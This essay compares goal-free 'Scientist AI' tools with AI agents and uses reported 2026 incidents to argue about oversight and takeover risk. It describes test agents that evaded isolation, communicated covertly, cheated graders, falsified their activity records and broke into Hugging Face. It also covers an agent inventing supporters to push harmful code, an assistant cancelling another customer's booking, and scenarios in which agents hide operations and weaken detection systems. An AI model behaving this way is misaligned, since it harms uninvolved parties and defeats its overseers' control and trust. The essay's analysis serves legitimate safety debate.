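Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, wants to build a very capable system with no goals that power could help it achieve. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call it "Scientist AI". One part would generate theories to explain what people have observed, and the other would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. Bengio and his colleagues think such a system could help people design experiments and speed up research without acting on its own.

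They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goals, a list that resembles Aguirre's three properties. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and its only action would be to give probabilities. Removing one of the three should be enough to prevent the danger, but they restrict both goals and the ability to act because each property is a matter of degree.

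Today's chatbots may pick up goals in training. They first learn to imitate human writing, which could pass on human drives, and developers then reward them for answers people like, which encourages flattery. Scientist AI would treat a company's statement that its product is safe only as evidence that the company said so, and would separately estimate whether the product is safe.

Training would also never reward the system for the effects of its predictions. An election forecast can change how people vote, so a system rewarded for accurate forecasts might learn to make self-fulfilling ones. Bengio and colleagues would train the system on fixed data, and could ask it what would happen if its forecast had no influence on the world.

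A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), proves that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if certain assumptions hold. The reasoning is that a predictor could cause serious harm only by underestimating danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Suppose it had to mislead people on 20 questions, and each answer had a 10% chance of being wrong in the required direction by accident. If the errors were independent, the chance of all 20 occurring would be one in 10²⁰. But errors with a common cause tend to occur together, so the result depends heavily on the assumption that nothing in training favours the dangerous pattern. The paper also does not cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes, and it gives requirements but no finished algorithm for one essential part of the system.

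Even if the proof applies, anyone with access to the predictor could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent with a certain goal would do next and carrying out the answers. Companies can already do this with a chatbot. Bengio and colleagues accept this, and suggest using another copy of the predictor as a guardrail that blocks any action with too high a probability of harm. They say the guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the AI it guards. A developer would therefore need a safe predictor at least as good as its best agent, and would have to leave the guardrail on even when it blocked actions the developer wanted to take. They conclude that technical solutions are not enough without laws and treaties.

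### Why people turn tools into agents

Gwern thinks people will not be content with tools, because they rarely want advice for its own sake. Someone who asks Google Maps for a route wants to be at the destination, preferably without driving. Tools are also slower, because they have to wait for a person. If a human overseer takes up half the time a trading system needs for each decision, a competitor can go twice as fast by removing the overseer.

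People also become worse at checking AI as it improves. Gwern gives the example of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose between the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicking on the wrong thing. People who only approve a machine's choices may also lose the skill they would need to notice a bad one.

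Chess makes the argument look stronger than it is, because its rules never change, everyone can see who won, and nobody gets hurt if the program loses. A hospital might not find out for months whether its AI had made the right decision, and the hospital would be liable for a wrong one, so it has better reasons to keep paying a person to check. But that person might end up approving everything, like the general in Aguirre's example.

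Gwern also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to collect and how long to think about a problem will learn more efficiently. He adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to only answer questions. The proof holds only if the agent has learned when not to act. It also covers only performance, while people usually want a tool because they think it is safer.

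The commercial argument is the stronger one, and developers' behaviour supports it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, observes that AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them. Forty percent of large firms told McKinsey they were expanding their use of agents, which is some evidence of that demand. But firms that want agents may still want to supervise them, so Gwern could be right about agents and Kapoor and Narayanan about oversight.

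### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well agents running its models could exploit software flaws. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents found ways to communicate, reached the internet, and broke into both OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to do any of this. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

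*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on six days that researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

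The agents had found a way to get the right answers within hours. They expected the automatic marking system to reject answers obtained by cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the marking system worked. But as Lu and Bengio (2026) explain in *AI Safety*, the system checked only whether the answer was correct. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others. Some also tried to falsify the records of what they had done, although the investigators found that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

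The investigation covered one week in July and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI's own review found that its agents had cheated in increasingly complex ways during training, and that the training had reinforced the cheating. The agents also rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible, and they adopted goals from one another. One agent reasoned that it should not harm real systems and paused, but another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

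OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the company blames its alignment work, meaning its efforts to make models behave as intended, as much as its security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. One team noticed some of the forbidden communication in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its importance.

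Anthropic later disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during security tests run by outside parties. Lu and Bengio recount that the testers told the agents they were in a simulation with no internet access, but that a configuration error had left the machines online. In one case, an older model carried on after recognising that its target was probably real, while in another, a newer model concluded the same and stopped.

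### What a badly set-up test can show

An agent that attacks a real computer after its testers have said the computer is part of a simulation is acting on false information, like a soldier who fires live rounds in a training exercise after being told they are blanks. Most of what happened in Anthropic's tests is therefore weak evidence of how the models would treat a target they knew to be real. The older model that carried on is much more worrying. But two models, one that carried on and one that stopped, are too few to show that newer models are safer.

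OpenAI's incident is harder to excuse, because the agents' written reasoning sometimes acknowledged that they were outside the task they had been given. But the test made misbehaviour more likely by including 198 tasks, out of 898, that OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. Developers can reduce this problem by teaching agents to give up, but customers will also set impossible tasks, often without realising it.

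None of these tests can measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards and the tests of both companies' models called for hacking. Even a very low rate could matter. If one task in a million led to a serious break-in, a company whose agents performed ten million tasks a day would have about ten break-ins a day.

Lu and Bengio describe an ordinary case from Australia in which a man who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class asked an AI assistant whether it could move him up. It cancelled the booking of the person at the top of the list, which moved him to third. He asked it to undo this immediately, but it could not. The harm was small, but nobody had asked the assistant to hack anything or told it that the other customer was part of a simulation.

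They also mention a case in which an agent deceived people rather than a marking system. In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had given its agents internet access on purpose, one agent tried to get harmful code into an unrelated public software project. It invented people who supported the change, and kept pressing the person in charge of the project even after someone had identified the code as harmful.

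OpenAI had decided not to give its agents internet access or a way to communicate, but the agents obtained both. This one case is enough to show that a developer cannot limit an AI's power simply by deciding to, though it does not show that better security would have failed.

### Whether the pauses support the claim about incentives

In response, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. It held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, after introducing new safety requirements, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)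 reports that the leading developers had by then signed a joint letter on "pacing" the frontier.

Kapoor and Narayanan can reasonably count some of this as support, especially the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Businesses have good reason not to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI chose not to sell this one even though OpenAI faced strong competitors.

The training pause is weaker support, because it came only after agents had broken into another company. OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost", but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes experts as saying that the computing power used to investigate had probably cost $4 million to $15 million. At $40 billion a year, OpenAI's sales would bring in $15 million in less than four hours. Delaying its best models by two weeks may have cost far more than that, but OpenAI continued its smaller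 training runs and its work on products. Axios noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

Market incentives are also weakest for AI that developers use only internally. Customers can refuse to buy an agent that breaks into other companies' computers, but they have no say over a research model that isn't for sale. Some of the harm from OpenAI's test fell on Hugging Face, which had not agreed to it. The case for regulation is therefore stronger for AI that companies use internally than for AI they sell, although most of the incentives that Kapoor and Narayanan describe apply to AI that is sold.

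OpenAI responded by promising closer monitoring, better isolation and stricter standards of behaviour so that it could safely continue to train agents rather than return to tools. We would expect this if companies want both agents and oversight. Oversight will then have to keep up with the agents, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's records in 2026 are not encouraging, since both discovered their break-ins after they had happened.

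### Christiano's warning

In 2018, Christiano argued that smooth progress would probably alarm people before overwhelmingly powerful AI arrived. In November 2026, he gave three lectures in Toronto on why he was alarmed. He had joined the board of OpenAI's foundation two months earlier but was speaking only for himself. In the text he published with Wiblin, he warns of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover, he means AI systems pursuing goals would decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them would have as little chance as one person against the American military.

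Christiano argues that current training methods produce models that try to get high scores, by cheating if necessary. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the Hugging Face incident unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not come to see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

He also expects AI to become much more capable very soon. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) describes a test he cited, based on freelance jobs that take about ten hours. AI did fewer than 2% of the jobs acceptably a year earlier and about 40% by November. Over two months, his estimate of the chance that AI progress would keep accelerating had risen from a half to about two-thirds, though he had low confidence in it.

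Christiano acknowledges that he has no model for calculating the risk, so his estimates are personal judgements. He said that a takeover would be something like a coin flip if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, and that he hoped the real risk was much lower. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. Not everyone shares his alarm. According to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, Gary Marcus had earlier said that AI could worsen serious dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but that he saw no credible scenario in which humanity would soon die out. However, Marcus was discussing extinction, which a takeover would not necessarily cause.

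The two things missing from the July incident are a good reason for doubt. Agents that break into a company to get better marks may be far from trying to rule the world. But even that modest goal led the agents to attack a company that had nothing to do with their task, and much more capable agents with equally modest goals could do much more damage.

### How control could be lost by degrees

Christiano expects any AI takeover to happen in stages. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reports that he described a snowball effect in which AI gains control of one company, spreads through the internet, absorbs other companies and recruits human allies.

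*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity, suggests how this might start. Agents would keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, weaken the systems meant to detect it, and draw in newer models as the company built them. Meanwhile, the company would hand more of its work to AI, until the agents controlled its operations and the development of its future models. By then, governments and armies might depend on the company's models too.

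In late August, Cotra thought the best agents could probably start such an operation within six months. She also felt that the incident was more than halfway from the simple cheating of early 2026 to a full takeover. That fraction is hard to interpret, because nobody knows how far away a takeover is. Her sequence of stages is more useful, and none of them requires an event that the company would be sure to notice.

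Others also describe loss of control as a process. IST's *Q&A* (2026) predicts that it will happen "gradually, and then suddenly", a phrase from Hemingway about bankruptcy. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes degrees of loss of control.

People could also lose control without any hidden operation. Suppose a company's staff can carefully review 1,000 of its AI's decisions a day, and the AI now makes 1,000. If the number of decisions the AI makes doubles every four months, the staff will be able to review half of them after four months and less than 1% after 28 months, even if nobody decides to end human oversight. The company could use a second AI to pick out the decisions that deserve attention, but it would then have to trust the second AI. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano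 predicts that people will soon have to rely on AI to check AI because large parts of AI development will be extremely hard for them to follow.

The "gradual disempowerment" argument applies similar reasoning to whole societies. Governments and companies take account of ordinary people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI took over those roles, institutions would have less reason to serve people, even if every AI obeyed its owner. Each step might make sense by itself, because a firm that refused to replace its staff would lose business to one that did. Christiano makes the related point that it is risky not to use AI when others are using it (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026).

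This argument is speculative, and people can have influence without being economically useful. Pensioners, for example, have a lot of political power in many countries. But those countries' governments still depend on other people's work, and nobody knows whether elections would protect people as well in a society that needed almost no human work.

### Why the lack of a line is not reassuring

Kapoor and Narayanan find it reassuring that no critical level of capability would end human control. If they are right, a developer need not fear that a slight improvement in its models will make it lose control overnight. But people would also have no clear point at which to stop handing work over to AI, because each additional piece can look as safe as the last.

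A company whose AI does a tenth of the work could switch it off for a week. If the AI does nine-tenths of the work and the people who used to do that work have left, a week without it might bankrupt the company. At some point in between, switching the AI off stops being a realistic option even though the switch still works, and the company may not find this out until it needs to switch the AI off.

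A company could look for this point by regularly running its business without AI, as hospitals test their backup generators. It could also decide in advance how much work it will hand over, for the same reason that Aguirre wants a legal limit on computation. These rules provide a warning that would not otherwise exist, but they cost money every year, and a company under pressure from competitors would be tempted to relax them. They would also fail to reveal agents that behaved well whenever someone was checking.

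The events of 2026 partly confirm what Christiano expected in 2018. Weaker systems misbehaved before overwhelmingly powerful ones existed, and many people were alarmed. But the warning was easy to miss. OpenAI took about two months to understand what its staff had first seen in May, even though the agents made little effort to hide from people. Cotra is not sure there will be another warning as clear, because future agents may cover their tracks better and companies may hide the problem.

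### What this means for a developer with a lead

The leading developer has the most capable models and often uses them before anyone else sees them, so it is likely to encounter new kinds of misbehaviour first, without a competitor's mistakes to learn from. It also has the most to lose from careful oversight.

If a developer is six months ahead but careful supervision slows it to 80% of its rival's monthly progress, the rival will catch up in 30 months. If supervision slows it to half the rival's progress, the rival will catch up in a year. A lead could therefore give the developer time to be more cautious, and it might use that time to build a guardrail as capable as its best agent. But it could not also use the whole lead to pull further ahead.

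States face a similar choice. A state that hoped to disarm a nuclear rival before its lead ran out would probably have to rely mostly on software, since new weapons take too long to build. Its AI would need to break into many well-defended networks at almost the same time, and waiting for a person to approve each step could ruin the attack. So the use of AI most likely to make a lead decisive is one of the hardest to carry out with an AI kept as a tool.

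If the state used agents instead, it would have to make them very good at breaking into computers and give them wide freedom to do so. It would also need strong evidence that they would attack only the targets it had chosen and leave its own systems alone. OpenAI's agents failed to do either in July 2026, and nobody has yet shown that the methods for controlling more capable agents work. According to Antena 3, Christiano's examples of these methods are using weaker models to supervise stronger ones and monitoring a model's written reasoning. A government could test its agents in simulations first, but they might behave differently once they knew the targets were real.
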